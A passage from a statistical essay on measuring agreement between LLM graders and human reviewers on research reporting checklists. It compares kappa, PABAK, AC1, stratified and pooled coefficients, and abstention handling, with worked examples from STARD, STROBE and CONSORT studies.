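Here the sum is 11.1 + 1.4 = 12.5. If percent agreement is known, Fleiss' kappa can therefore be calculated from AC1, and vice versa, so a study that reports all three gives only two independent pieces of information. PABAK always lies between Fleiss' kappa and AC1. Cohen's kappa can be used in place of Fleiss' when the two graders' totals are close.

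The conversion is useful when a paper reports only kappa or only AC1. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compares how AI providers fail at commercial recommendations, reports 95.1% agreement between providers, a chance baseline of 93.0% and a kappa of 0.29. The AC1 would have been about 0.95. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events in video, reports AC1 but not kappa for its quality checks, and describes its decisions as "highly reliable across all domains". On surgical videos, two annotators agreed 83% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.782. If the decision was a plain accept or reject, kappa was between 0.10 and 0.33, depending on how the 83% was rounded.

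PABAK and AC1 also depend on q, the number of verdicts available, even if graders never use some of them. Suppose the graders in the running example could also have answered "not applicable" but never did. PABAK would rise from 0.84 to 0.88 and AC1 from 0.910 to 0.915, because a guesser would have three verdicts to choose from. Kappa would stay the same. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports PABAK and AC1 values that assume different numbers of verdicts. Its two annotators agreed on 184 of 200 pairs of answers, judging 183 of them equivalent. The reported PABAK of 0.840 assumes two verdicts, but two verdicts would give an AC1 of 0.912, and the reported 0.918 requires more than two.

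AC2 extends AC1 to ordered verdicts such as "satisfied", "partly satisfied" and "not satisfied". It gives partial credit when two verdicts are close, for example half a point for "satisfied" against "partly satisfied". Its chance term is the average credit from uniform guessing, multiplied by AC1's estimate of how often graders guess. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of legal document retrieval, recommends AC2 for skewed labels because the denominators of kappa and alpha shrink towards zero. AC2's denominator doesn't, but its chance term still shrinks as the verdicts concentrate in one category.

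### Why the always-yes grader comes out ahead

The table compares four graders with the same human, who found 70 omissions among 1,000 items. The second grader marks 950 items "satisfied", as many as the LLM grader does, but chooses them at random. The fourth catches 35 of the 70 omissions and also flags 35 items that the human judged satisfied.

| Grader | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
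|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM grader | 0.920 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.910 |
| LLM's verdicts, shuffled | 0.887 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.873 |
| Always-yes grader | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.925 |
| Grader that catches half the omissions | 0.930 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.920 |

PABAK ranks the always-yes grader above the LLM grader because percent agreement does. AC1 gives the always-yes grader a further advantage. Marking every item "satisfied" raises the mean rate of "satisfied" from 94% to 96.5%, which lowers the chance term from 0.113 to 0.068. At equal agreement, AC1 therefore scores the more lopsided grader higher, which is why the always-yes grader scores slightly above even the one that finds half the omissions.

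The shuffled row matters more for interpreting a published AC1. Verdicts with no connection to the documents score 0.87 on average, so the LLM grader's 0.91 should be compared with 0.87 rather than zero. If two graders mark items "satisfied" at the same rate but independently, AC1 is 2 − 1/P, where P is the proportion of items on which they agree. This gives 0.50 when 79% of verdicts are "satisfied" and 0.90 when 95% are. Two graders who mark every item "satisfied" would score 1 on both AC1 and PABAK. Kappa would be undefined because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, labels that are all passes contain no variation from which to estimate agreement above chance.

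In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects reports of AI harms from social media, two annotators checked samples from each stage of an automated pipeline. In some samples, one annotator chose the dominant label every time, so kappa was 0.000. The paper attributes this to the prevalence paradox and takes the high AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. The annotators may well have been right about every case, but an annotator who had stopped reading would have produced the same labels. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which has two models label research papers, falls back on percent agreement and AC1 for a set of papers where one side's labels are all identical by design. With one side fixed, AC1 can be calculated from the reported percent agreement alone.

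### What AC1's defenders can answer

The best defense of AC1 is that it was designed for graders whose competence isn't in doubt. When two trained auditors both mark "abstract present" on 192 articles, neither is guessing, yet kappa attributes nearly all of those matches to chance. If the question is whether a second auditor would have returned nearly the same verdicts, the answer is yes. A grader who never opens the document violates AC1's assumption that non-random verdicts are correct, but reliability indices aren't designed to detect graders who are consistently wrong.

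Gwet's simulations support AC1 on those terms. Two simulated raters classified between 20 and 100 cases, of which 95% were truly positive on average. Each rater guessed with equal odds on a set share of cases and classified the rest correctly. Gwet could therefore compute the true reliability, which is the number of matches without a guess divided by the number of cases left after removing matches that involved a guess. When both raters guessed on 5% of cases, AC1 was at most 0.8% too low on average over 500 samples at each setting, while PABAK was 4 to 5% too low and kappa was 32 to 39% too low. When one rater guessed on 20% of cases, AC1 was within about 2% of the true value, but kappa was 56 to 60% too low.

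AC1 also varied much less between samples. With 100 cases and 5% guessing, its standard deviation was about 0.03, against 0.16 for kappa. This is less of an advantage than it looks, because a coefficient that barely changes when the grader gets better or worse will also vary little between samples. On the checklist, with the graders' totals fixed, AC1 can only lie between 0.86 and 0.98.

The raters in the simulation guess by coin flip, which is the assumption behind AC1. For a grader that always answers yes, AC1 is 0.92, but true reliability by Gwet's definition is 0, because the grader judges nothing and all its matches are guesses.

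Shankar and Bangdiwala's *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares six coefficients on 14 small tables and across a range of prevalences. AC1 and Bangdiwala's B-statistic changed least as the verdicts became lopsided. When the raters' sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, only B behaved well, and the paper recommends reporting B together with a chart of the table. B is the sum of the squared counts in the two agreement cells, divided by the sum of the products of each verdict's row and column totals. On the checklist, B is 0.914 for the LLM grader and 0.930 for the always-yes grader, so it puts them in the same wrong order. The paper treats closeness to observed agreement as a strength, but on a lopsided table any coefficient that stays close to observed agreement must score an always-yes grader highly.

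Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) use the same criterion in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* and advise using AC1 in every case. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. On whether a trial randomised individuals or whole communities, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. One evaluator answered "individual" for all 57 trials. The other two answered "community" four and six times, and the published figures fit only if they both gave that answer for exactly one trial. Zec and colleagues reasonably suggest that trials of individuals are the norm. On trial design, however, they write that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise designs less common than "parallel". This describes graders who give the usual answer when they don't know, and AC1 for that question was 0.781.

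### Positive and negative agreement

Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein, who described the paradoxes of kappa, didn't propose a new single coefficient. They suggested reporting agreement separately for the two verdicts. Positive agreement is the number of items that both graders mark "satisfied", divided by the average number that each marks "satisfied". Negative agreement does the same for "not satisfied":

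Positive agreement = 900 / ((930 + 950) / 2) = 0.957

Negative agreement = 20 / ((70 + 50) / 2) = 0.333

For the always-yes grader, agreement about satisfied items is 0.964 and agreement about omissions is 0. Reporting both values reveals the poor agreement about omissions that the single figures conceal. Observed agreement conceals it because it is an average of the two values, weighted by the share of each verdict. For the other grader, this average is 0.94 × 0.957 + 0.06 × 0.333 = 0.92, so agreement about omissions gets only 6% of the weight.

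Neither figure is corrected for chance, but chance agreement on the rare verdict is low. Shuffling the LLM grader's verdicts would give a negative agreement of 0.06. Negative agreement equals the F1 score with "not satisfied" as the target class, which machine-learning papers already report.

Gwet introduces the paradox with an example in which two raters classify 125 people and agree on 118, or 94.4%. Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests, and AC1 is 0.94. Positive agreement is 0.97, but negative agreement is 0 because the raters made seven negative calls between them and never about the same person. Whether this counts as high reliability depends on whether anyone needs the negative calls.

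Like kappa, negative agreement falls as omissions become rare. A grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity, compared with a faultless reference, has a negative agreement of 0.95 when half the items are satisfied, 0.66 when 95% are and 0.28 when 99% are. An estimate based on seven negative calls is also very imprecise. The advantage of negative agreement is that readers can see the cause of a low value in the counts.

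### The same skew as a reason for opposite choices

Recent AI papers regularly mention lopsided labels when they justify their choice of statistic. They then choose differently.

Many researchers choose AC1 when verdicts are lopsided. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) used it instead of kappa to compare LLMs that select papers for literature reviews, because in some reviews nearly every paper gets the same decision. In support, it cites *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of 67 patients that Gwet co-authored. The LLMs' mean AC1 with each other was 0.830. Human screeners had included 12% of the papers, and LLMs that each picked about that share at random would reach 0.7. The LLMs missed around half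 of the papers that the human screeners had judged relevant.

Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, chose AC1 for search-engine relevance labels because kappa "collapses under class imbalance". Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, chose it for LLM judges that look for eight tactics in players' messages. They report high agreement on apologies and compliments, but if those tactics are rare in the 128 messages, a judge that never reported one would also score well. They grade AC1 with cut-offs of 0.61 and 0.80, which Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, and *AnyGroundBench* uses the same scale. Vach and Gerke advise against this. The shuffled verdicts illustrate the problem, since their score of 0.87 would count as almost perfect agreement on that scale.

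Zhao and colleagues reported PABAK and AC1 but omitted kappa because it drops sharply when verdicts are skewed. Their annotators agreed 184 times, and all but one of those agreements were on "equivalent", which readers can see from the counts but not from the coefficients.

Other papers rely on percent agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports it alongside alpha and kappa so that readers can separate inconsistent judging from artefacts of imbalance, for instance when nearly every answer to "did the model refuse?" is no. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court rulings, moved kappa to an appendix because the ratings bunch at one value. For the form of the summaries, exact agreement was 78.6% on 28 issues and kappa was −0.11. If the ratings used only two adjacent scores, as the identical linear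 and quadratic weighted kappas suggest, these figures imply that the raters never agreed on the lower score, so negative agreement was 0.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067 and a PABAK of 0.853. For the comparison between the experts and an LLM pipeline, it gives only percent agreement, 95.7%, and concludes that the pipeline is on a par with the experts or slightly better. But the experts' agreement and kappa imply that they labelled roughly 96% of the items "correct", so a grader who labelled everything "correct" would have agreed with them about as often as the pipeline did.

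Other papers choose kappa because of the skew. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested LLM judges of chatbot replies to users with psychosis. They expected mostly negative judgments and preferred kappa on the grounds that it "handles class imbalance in a robust manner". *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, and reports kappa because raw agreement misleads when one classifier calls nearly everything faithful. On one type of prompt, 883 of the 885 disagreements were in the same direction and kappa was 0.06. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* calls its kappa of 0.29 "more honest" than its 95.1% agreement.

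People who choose AC1 and people who choose kappa mean different things by a robust coefficient, and both are right about the property they have in mind. The first group wants a coefficient that stays high when competent graders judge lopsided material, and the second wants one that a grader can't raise by always giving the same answer. No coefficient computed from the paired verdicts can do both, because a constant grader and a competent one can produce nearly the same table. *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports kappa and AC1 side by side as complementary, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement metrics, notes that other language-processing studies have done the same. Reporting both is better than choosing one, although the conversion formula shows that the second coefficient adds no information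 beyond percent agreement and the first.

### Chance for an LLM that answers "satisfied" when unsure

The choice of baseline therefore depends on what the grader does when it can't tell. There is some evidence that LLM graders are lenient. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses an LLM to mark answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge's main error was to accept criteria that the human markers had rejected. The paper describes this as the preferable bias for ranking models. In an audit it is the more harmful one, because each such error lets an omission pass. Mohtadi and Demartini review similar findings from search, where LLMs over-predict relevance and their "not relevant" labels are more dependable. LLMs aren't always lenient, though. In one of Huotala and colleagues' literature reviews, they rejected 74% of the 104 papers, all of which the human screeners had included.

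Suppose an LLM grader correctly judges a share *s* of the items and guesses on the rest, and the human reference is faultless. Let *s* be one fifth, with 70 omissions among 1,000 items as before. If the LLM guesses by coin flip, it agrees with the human on 60% of items, and AC1 is 0.37, PABAK is 0.20 and kappa is 0.06. If it always guesses "satisfied", agreement rises to 94.4%, AC1 to 0.94, PABAK to 0.89 and kappa to 0.32, although the LLM still judges only one fifth of the items.

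Gwet's formula for the true reliability of a coin-tossing rater paired with a faultless one is 2s / (1 + s), or 0.33 here. AC1 comes close to that for the LLM that tosses a coin. For the LLM that defaults to "satisfied", kappa works out as

κ = 2vs / (1 + (2v − 1)s)

where v is the prevalence. As v approaches 1 this becomes 2s / (1 + s), so on a lopsided checklist kappa gives a defaulting grader almost exactly the score that Gwet's formula gives a coin-tosser who judges the same share of items.

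Of the three baselines, kappa's shuffle suits an LLM that says "satisfied" when unsure. Using AC1 or PABAK requires evidence that the LLM's guesses are split evenly. If the LLM does default to "satisfied", the share of omissions it catches is a more direct estimate of *s*, because it catches an omission only when it has judged the item. The LLM grader in the running example caught 20 of 70 omissions, or 29%. It also raised 30 objections that the human rejected, which a pure default to "satisfied" can't produce, so at least some of its errors have another source.

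## What one coefficient for a whole checklist hides

The coefficients so far treat the 1,000 verdicts in the running example as one list, but the verdicts come from 20 items, and documents may satisfy some items nearly always and others hardly ever. Two graders who know which items authors tend to leave out will agree far more often than they would if their verdicts were shuffled, even if neither opens a document. A kappa calculated on the whole list counts this extra agreement as agreement beyond chance.

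### Pooled, per-item and per-document coefficients

A *pooled coefficient* uses every verdict in the audit to measure whether two graders give the same verdicts overall. A *per-item coefficient* uses the verdicts on a single item, so it measures whether the graders agree about which documents omit that piece of information. A *per-document coefficient* compares the graders' overall results for each document, such as the number of items satisfied or a pass mark. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting all three when a checklist has more than a handful of criteria.

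*Reproducibility of the STARD checklist* (Smidt, Rutjes and colleagues, 2006) reports agreement for both the whole checklist and its individual entries. STARD is the reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. Pairs of reviewers scored 32 articles and settled their disagreements, and the same reviewers repeated the process almost two years later. The two sets of verdicts agreed 85% of the time, with a pooled kappa of 0.70. For single entries (31, because some of the 25 items have two parts), kappa ranged from −0.03 to 1.00. The mean of the 30 published values is 0.56.

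Per-item kappas are just as sensitive to prevalence as pooled ones. On five items the two assessments agreed about 30 of the 32 articles, yet kappa was −0.03, 0.47, 0.48, 0.71 and 0.87. The negative value is no cause for concern, because it comes from an item on clinical applicability for which each round marked one article "not reported", but not the same article. The kappa of 0.23 for reporting the severity of patients' disease is more worrying, because the assessments disagreed about 12 of the 32 articles. Smidt and colleagues found that on the worst items reviewers contradicted their own earlier verdicts as well as each other's, and concluded that the articles were unclear. They could not have identified those items from a pooled coefficient of 0.70.

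Per-document results can look good because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the running example, the LLM grader marks 19.0 of 20 items satisfied in the average document and the human marks 18.6, although the LLM overlooked 50 of the 70 omissions. Per-document results also depend on how much the documents vary. Smidt and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.79 for the total number of items reported per article. This is the variance between articles (10.7) divided by the sum of that variance and the random error variance (2.8). They had deliberately chosen the articles so that half reported more than half of the items and the rest reported fewer. If the standard deviation between articles had been half as large, with the same errors, the correlation would have been 0.49.

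Kappa often varies widely across items. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Impact of STRICTA and CONSORT Recommendations*, an audit of acupuncture trials, reports an overall kappa of 0.78 on the acupuncture checklist, but six of the checklist's 31 items had kappas below 0.4. Reese and colleagues tested three LLM judges on replies to users with psychosis. The judges' overall kappas were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, but kappas for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

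### A pooled kappa of 0.81 from graders who never read the documents

Suppose a checklist has two items. Nearly every document satisfies the first, such as a statement of objectives, and hardly any satisfies the second, such as an account of missing data. Two graders work independently, without reading the documents. Each marks the first item satisfied for a random 95% of documents and the second for a random 5%.

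Within either item they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of documents, which is exactly what chance predicts. In the pooled table, however, each grader marks half of all verdicts satisfied, so chance agreement drops to 0.50:

pooled κ = (0.905 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.81

| Verdicts | Observed agreement | Chance agreement (kappa) | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually satisfied item | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.90 |
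| Rarely satisfied item | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Both items pooled | 0.905 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A kappa of 0.81 is "almost perfect", the top band of the Landis and Koch scale. Here it reflects only the graders' agreement on which item documents usually satisfy, because neither grader can tell one document from another. The pooled prevalence is 50%, so the usual warning sign, a skewed prevalence, is missing. Calculating AC1 within each item doesn't reveal the problem either.

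It is possible to work out how much of a pooled kappa comes from this source. One minus kappa is the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement that shuffling would produce. The shuffle can run over the whole list, as in ordinary pooled kappa, or only among the documents within each item, which leaves every item's rates intact. Multiplying the two ratios gives

1 − pooled κ = (1 − within-item κ) × (1 − item-rate κ)

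The within-item kappa measures how much the graders agree beyond the agreement expected if their verdicts were shuffled within each item. The item-rate kappa is the pooled kappa expected after that shuffle. In the two-item example, the within-item kappa is 0 and the item-rate kappa is 0.81.

The published counts for the STARD study give an observed disagreement of 15%. Shuffling within items would produce 36% disagreement, and shuffling everything would produce 50%. The within-item kappa is therefore 0.57, and the item-rate kappa is 0.29. The item-rate kappa is the pooled kappa that reviewers would have had if they knew only how often articles report each item.

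That is also the LLM grader's kappa in the running example, and the same doubt applies. Suppose all 70 omissions and all 50 of the LLM's objections were spread evenly over four of the 20 items. Those four items account for 200 verdicts, so objections placed among them at random would match 50 × 70 / 200 = 17.5 omissions on average, compared with the 20 the LLM actually caught. Random placement would therefore give a pooled kappa of 0.25, using no information about the documents except which items were difficult.

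Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with two criteria. The easy one "fires" on 80% of submissions and has a kappa of 0.9, while the hard one fires on 5% and has a kappa of 0.2. They put the pooled kappa near 0.85, although the two kappas average 0.55, and explain that decisions on the easy criterion dominate the pool. This explanation is incomplete if "fires" means that both graders mark the criterion satisfied at that rate. Each criterion then supplies half the decisions, and the pooled kappa is 0.89. Even if the graders agreed only at chance level within each criterion, the difference between 80% and 5% would produce a pooled kappa of 0.58.

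When an audit reports only one overall coefficient, readers can't tell how much of the agreement comes from knowing which items are usually satisfied and how much comes from judging the individual reports. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, scored 74 trial reports on CONSORT-AI, an extension of the trial checklist for AI interventions. Their two reviewers had an overall kappa of 0.81. Adherence ranged from 0 of 72 reports on one item to 73 of 74 on another, so the item rates alone must account for a good part of that kappa. Because adherence was so skewed across items, they also reported a PABAK of 0.84, but PABAK is a rescaled percent agreement and can't separate the two sources of agreement. Their item-by-item values, which can, are in a supplement.

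### Stratified kappa

Medical statisticians call this problem confounding. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a radiologist who is more likely to read an abnormality as breast cancer when the patient is elderly and has a family history of the disease. Two radiologists with that habit will agree more often, and an analysis that ignores age and family history may overstate how well they agree about the images. On a checklist, the item being graded is the confounder.

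In 1991, Barlow and colleagues proposed a remedy called *stratified kappa*, a weighted average of the kappas calculated within each group, or stratum. According to Banerjee and colleagues, weighting by the number of cases in each stratum gives the smallest mean squared error. If graders score every item on every document, all strata are the same size, and this weighting makes stratified kappa the mean of the per-item kappas, which is 0 for the two graders who read nothing.

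This method is weak on a lopsided checklist because each item has so few omissions. The running example has 70 omissions over 20 items, or an average of 3.5 per item. If each grader flags three of the 50 documents on an item, kappa is 0.65 when two of the flagged documents are the same, 0.29 when one is and −0.06 when none are. An average over 20 such items is steadier than any single item's kappa, but it is undefined if even one item's kappa is undefined.

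Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, describe a way around this, which is to average observed agreement and chance agreement separately over the items before applying the kappa formula. In simulations by De Vries and colleagues, the result was usually closer to the true kappa than the mean of the items' separate kappas was. The method is called "pooled kappa", but it is the within-item kappa described above, not a kappa computed from all verdicts in one table.

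The single coefficient also weights each item in proportion to 1 − p_e, so balanced items dominate and lopsided ones count for very little. In Rao and Callison-Burch's example, the easy criterion has a weight of 0.32 and the hard one 0.095, which gives a coefficient of 0.74, compared with a plain mean of 0.55. An auditor who mainly wants to catch unusual omissions should probably use the plain mean despite its noise.

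Either average makes most sense if the graders agree about equally well on every item, as Barlow and colleagues assumed. Banerjee and colleagues describe tests of that assumption. In the STARD study, kappa was 0.23 on one item and 1.00 on another. When the values differ that much, an auditor learns more from the full list than from its average.

#### Stratifying AC1

Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, developed the corresponding method for AC1, with a common value across strata and a test of whether the strata differ. This doesn't solve the problem, because AC1 is already high within each item. *Homogeneity Test of the First-Order Agreement Coefficient in a Stratified Design* gives a formula that makes the reason visible:

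AC1 = (1 + 2σ² − 4π(1 − π)) / (1 − 2π(1 − π))

Here π is the average probability that a document gets a "satisfied" verdict on the item, and σ² is the variance of that probability between documents. If σ² is zero, the graders treat all documents alike, but with π = 0.95, AC1 is still 0.81 / 0.905 = 0.90. The version of kappa for graders with equal rates is σ² / (π(1 − π)), which is zero in this case.

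#### Strata of documents

Agreement can vary between groups of documents as well as between groups of items. *Autorubric (2026)*, a framework for grading against lists of criteria, compares two LLM judges on research reports by three AI systems. Their kappa was 0.53 over all 2,793 pairs of verdicts, but 0.65 on reports by Grok3, the weakest system, and 0.40 on those by Gemini DeepResearch, the top-ranked one. The paper's explanation is that both judges can identify the same unmet criteria in a clearly weak report. If so, a grader validated on a mixture of good and bad documents may do considerably worse on a collection of good ones, such as the articles an auditor would check from a journal with strict reporting rules.

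### Items on which a grader never varies

If both graders mark an item satisfied for every document, kappa for that item is undefined, while AC1 and PABAK are 1. Those perfect scores correctly reflect the graders' agreement, but they aren't evidence that either grader would notice an omission.

Papers differ in how they handle items that receive the same rating every time. *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies* reports a kappa of 1 for a quality criterion on which all 27 of the articles it assessed received full marks. The method that Moons and Vandervieren describe drops these items without any indication in the result, because they add zero to both the numerator and the denominator. Rao and Callison-Burch advise marking them "NA" and reporting the counts, which is the safest option.

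The case is different when only one grader gives the same answer every time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited papers that compare AI systems on LLM-scored benchmarks. An LLM coded what each paper disclosed, and a human coded 30 of the papers without seeing the LLM's answers. They agreed 86.7% of the time on whether a paper states its number of test items. Anand reports kappa as undefined for this item because the human answered yes for every paper.

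In fact kappa is 0, as it is for the always-yes grader. Agreement of 86.7% is 26 papers out of 30, and since the human always said yes, the LLM must have said yes 26 times and no four times. Chance agreement is therefore also 26/30, so kappa is 0 divided by 4/30, which is 0. Phi, however, is undefined here because the human's grades have no variance. The STARD study contains the same error. On participant recruitment, one assessment credited 28 of the 32 articles and the other credited all 32, so kappa is 0, but the table reports "NA".

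The distinction changes the average kappa. Anand reports kappas of 1.00, 0.89, 0.65 and 0.45 for the other four disclosures, and a pooled kappa of 0.73. The mean of the four individual kappas is 0.75, but it falls to 0.60 when the fifth is included at its correct value.

The human found an item count in every paper, so the sample couldn't test whether the LLM would catch a paper without one. The LLM marked four papers as missing an item count, and the human disagreed each time. The kappa of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the LLM was bad at finding item counts. The tallies of papers marked as missing one, zero by the human and four by the LLM, are more useful than the kappa and much more useful than an AC1 of 0.85.

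### "Not applicable" and "cannot assess"

Many checklists allow verdicts other than "satisfied" and "unsatisfied". "Not applicable" is a judgement about the document, such as that an item on matching doesn't apply to a study that matched nobody. "Cannot assess" means that the grader declines to decide. To calculate a two-way coefficient, researchers have to exclude these verdicts or count them as unsatisfied. They can also keep them as a third category and calculate a three-way coefficient.

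Rao and Callison-Burch work through a table of 100 pairs of verdicts in which each grader abstains 20 times, ten of them on the same cases. Excluding every pair with an abstention leaves 70 pairs and a kappa of 0.42. Counting abstentions as unsatisfied gives 0.39, and treating them as a third category gives 0.37. The differences are small because the verdicts in the table are fairly balanced. When most items are satisfied, the way abstentions are handled can affect kappa more than the choice of grader does, as two variations on the running example show.

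| Verdicts | Exclude | Count as unsatisfied | Third category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Callison-Burch's 100 pairs | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Running example plus 200 pairs that both graders call "not applicable" | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Running example, but the LLM abstains on the 50 omissions it overlooked | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Including the 200 extra pairs raises kappa from 0.29 to about 0.8, although the LLM is no better at finding omissions than before. In those pairs, it has only agreed with the human that some items don't apply, such as items about case-control studies when the study is a cohort study. As in the two-item example, easy agreement about the type of item hides poor agreement about the documents. Counting "not applicable" as unsatisfied also records 200 omissions that no author made.

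Excluding "not applicable" items is therefore right when both graders agree that they don't apply, and it matches how Ko and colleagues calculated adherence. But exclusion also removes every item that only one grader marked "not applicable", and some of those disagreements are real errors. A grader that wrongly dismisses an awkward item as inapplicable, a mistake LLMs do make on research checklists, would not be penalized. The cleanest solution is to report separately how well the graders agree on which items apply, and then calculate kappa on the items both considered applicable.

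Excluding abstentions inflates kappa for a grader that abstains on the hard cases. In the last row, the LLM still marks only 20 of the 70 omissions as unsatisfied, but kappa nearly doubles to 0.56 because 50 mistakes are no longer counted. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that a coefficient on the remaining pairs describes the whole set only under strong assumptions, such as that abstentions are unrelated to what the verdict would have been. *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data (2019)* nevertheless recommends dropping incomplete pairs under certain assumptions about why ratings are missing, because in its simulations a separate category for missing ratings often biased kappa heavily. That advice suits ratings that somebody lost or never made, but an LLM's abstention may carry information, because the LLM may abstain precisely where the document is unclear.

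Whether to count an abstention as unsatisfied depends on what happens to it next. If a human checks every item that the LLM didn't pass, an abstention works just as well as an objection, and the 0.81 in the last row reasonably describes the LLM's performance as a filter. If nobody checks, those 50 omissions go unreported. On reporting checklists, an LLM that abstains because it can't find the information in the document has arguably found an omission and should have reported it.

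Readers need the abstention rate however abstentions are treated. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a kappa of 0.7 with 40% abstentions isn't comparable to a kappa of 0.7 with 5%. They recommend reporting *coverage*, the share of cases the grader judged, alongside its accuracy on those cases. The abstaining LLM in the table has 95% coverage and 97% accuracy on the covered items. Both figures look reassuring because the checklist has so few omissions, but the 5% of items on which the LLM abstained include 50 of the 70 omissions.

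## What studies of LLM graders on research checklists found

Studies of LLM graders on research checklists describe their agreement with humans as anything from "fair" to "almost perfect". The range narrows when the results are converted to the same statistic. The remaining differences depend on the model, but at least as much on the prompt and on what the human graders accepted as satisfied. GPT-4o caught a third of the omissions in one study and about 86% in another.

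### "Almost perfect" agreement on STROBE

Bilgin and colleagues compared eight sets of verdicts on 17 rheumatology articles. Five came from human reviewers (three junior, one mid-level and one senior), two from LLMs (ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, run in January 2026), and one from the checklists that the articles' authors had submitted. Each set contained 34 verdicts per article, or 578 in total. Overall agreement was 85.0% and AC1 was 0.826, which counts as "almost perfect" on the scale the study uses.

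Both figures cover all 28 pairs of the eight graders, so neither measures LLM-human agreement alone. Only 12 pairs match an LLM with a reviewer or an author, and the rest match two humans or the two LLMs. Most pairs had an AC1 above 0.80, so the LLMs' grades can't have differed greatly from the humans' overall.

The study reports AC1 instead of kappa because of the prevalence paradox, but the two published figures are enough to estimate kappa. With three possible verdicts, AC1's chance term is half the probability P_d that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool differ. Hence

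p_e(AC1) = 1 − 0.150 / 0.174 = 0.138

P_d = 2 × 0.138 = 0.276

κ_F = 1 − 0.150 / 0.276 = 0.46

Because the published figures are rounded, this version of Fleiss' kappa could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.48. The calculation assumes that both figures pool every verdict, that no verdicts are missing, and that "not applicable" counts as a third category. With only two categories, kappa would be slightly negative, which is hard to believe when articles satisfy some checklist items much more often than others. The same figures imply that about 84% of all verdicts were "yes".

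On the same scale, the agreement is "almost perfect" by AC1 and "moderate" by kappa. Even the kappa of 0.46 includes any agreement that came from knowing which items articles usually satisfy.

On six items, including the abstract, the objectives and the limitations, both LLMs had an AC1 of 1.000 with every human. All eight graders almost certainly answered "yes" on these items for all 17 articles, in which case a grader that always answered "yes" would have had the same AC1.

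Agreement was much lower on item 12(d), which covers loss to follow-up in cohort studies. Gemini 3 Pro and the senior reviewer had an AC1 of −0.252. (The body of the preprint by Bilgin and colleagues omits the minus sign, but its abstract and the journal version include it.) If both graded all 17 articles, they must have agreed on exactly two to produce that value. Each of the three possible verdicts must also have appeared at least four times across their 34 verdicts, so they disagreed partly about whether the item applied.

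The LLMs were probably stricter than the human graders. The prompt told them to score anything implicit, vague or partly reported as "no" and not to infer missing details, whereas experienced reviewers often do infer them. Bilgin and colleagues acknowledge that, without a reference standard, they can't tell whether this strictness was correct. On item 12(e), sensitivity analyses, the LLMs agreed moderately with the senior reviewer but little with the papers' own authors (AC1 of 0.071 for ChatGPT and 0.272 for Gemini), perhaps because authors grade their own reporting generously.

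The journal version, published in May 2026, adds repeat runs on nine of the articles. Three runs of ChatGPT-5.2 agreed with each other at AC1 values between 0.883 and 0.917. If the verdicts were distributed as in the main comparison, the model changed roughly 7 to 10% of its verdicts from one run to the next, which is large compared with the 15% on which different graders disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available, so the researchers compared its original verdicts with new ones from Gemini 3.1 and found AC1 values from 0.836 to 0.915.

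### "Fair" agreement on CONSORT

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* introduced a benchmark called RCTBench and found much weaker agreement between LLM and human graders. Two methodologists graded each of 150 trials on 37 sub-items, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. Of the 5,550 reference verdicts, 69.7% were "compliant", and the rest were split almost evenly between "non-compliant" and "not applicable". Sixteen LLMs then graded the same trials without examples. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest kappas, at 0.282 and 0.280, while two Llama 4 models fell just below zero.

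The kappa for Gemini-2.5-Flash is too low for its accuracy, which was 80.6%. Chance agreement is an average of the reference's three rates, weighted by how often the LLM gives each verdict, so it can't exceed the largest of the three, 69.7%. The lowest possible kappa is then

κ ≥ (0.806 − 0.697) / (1 − 0.697) = 0.36

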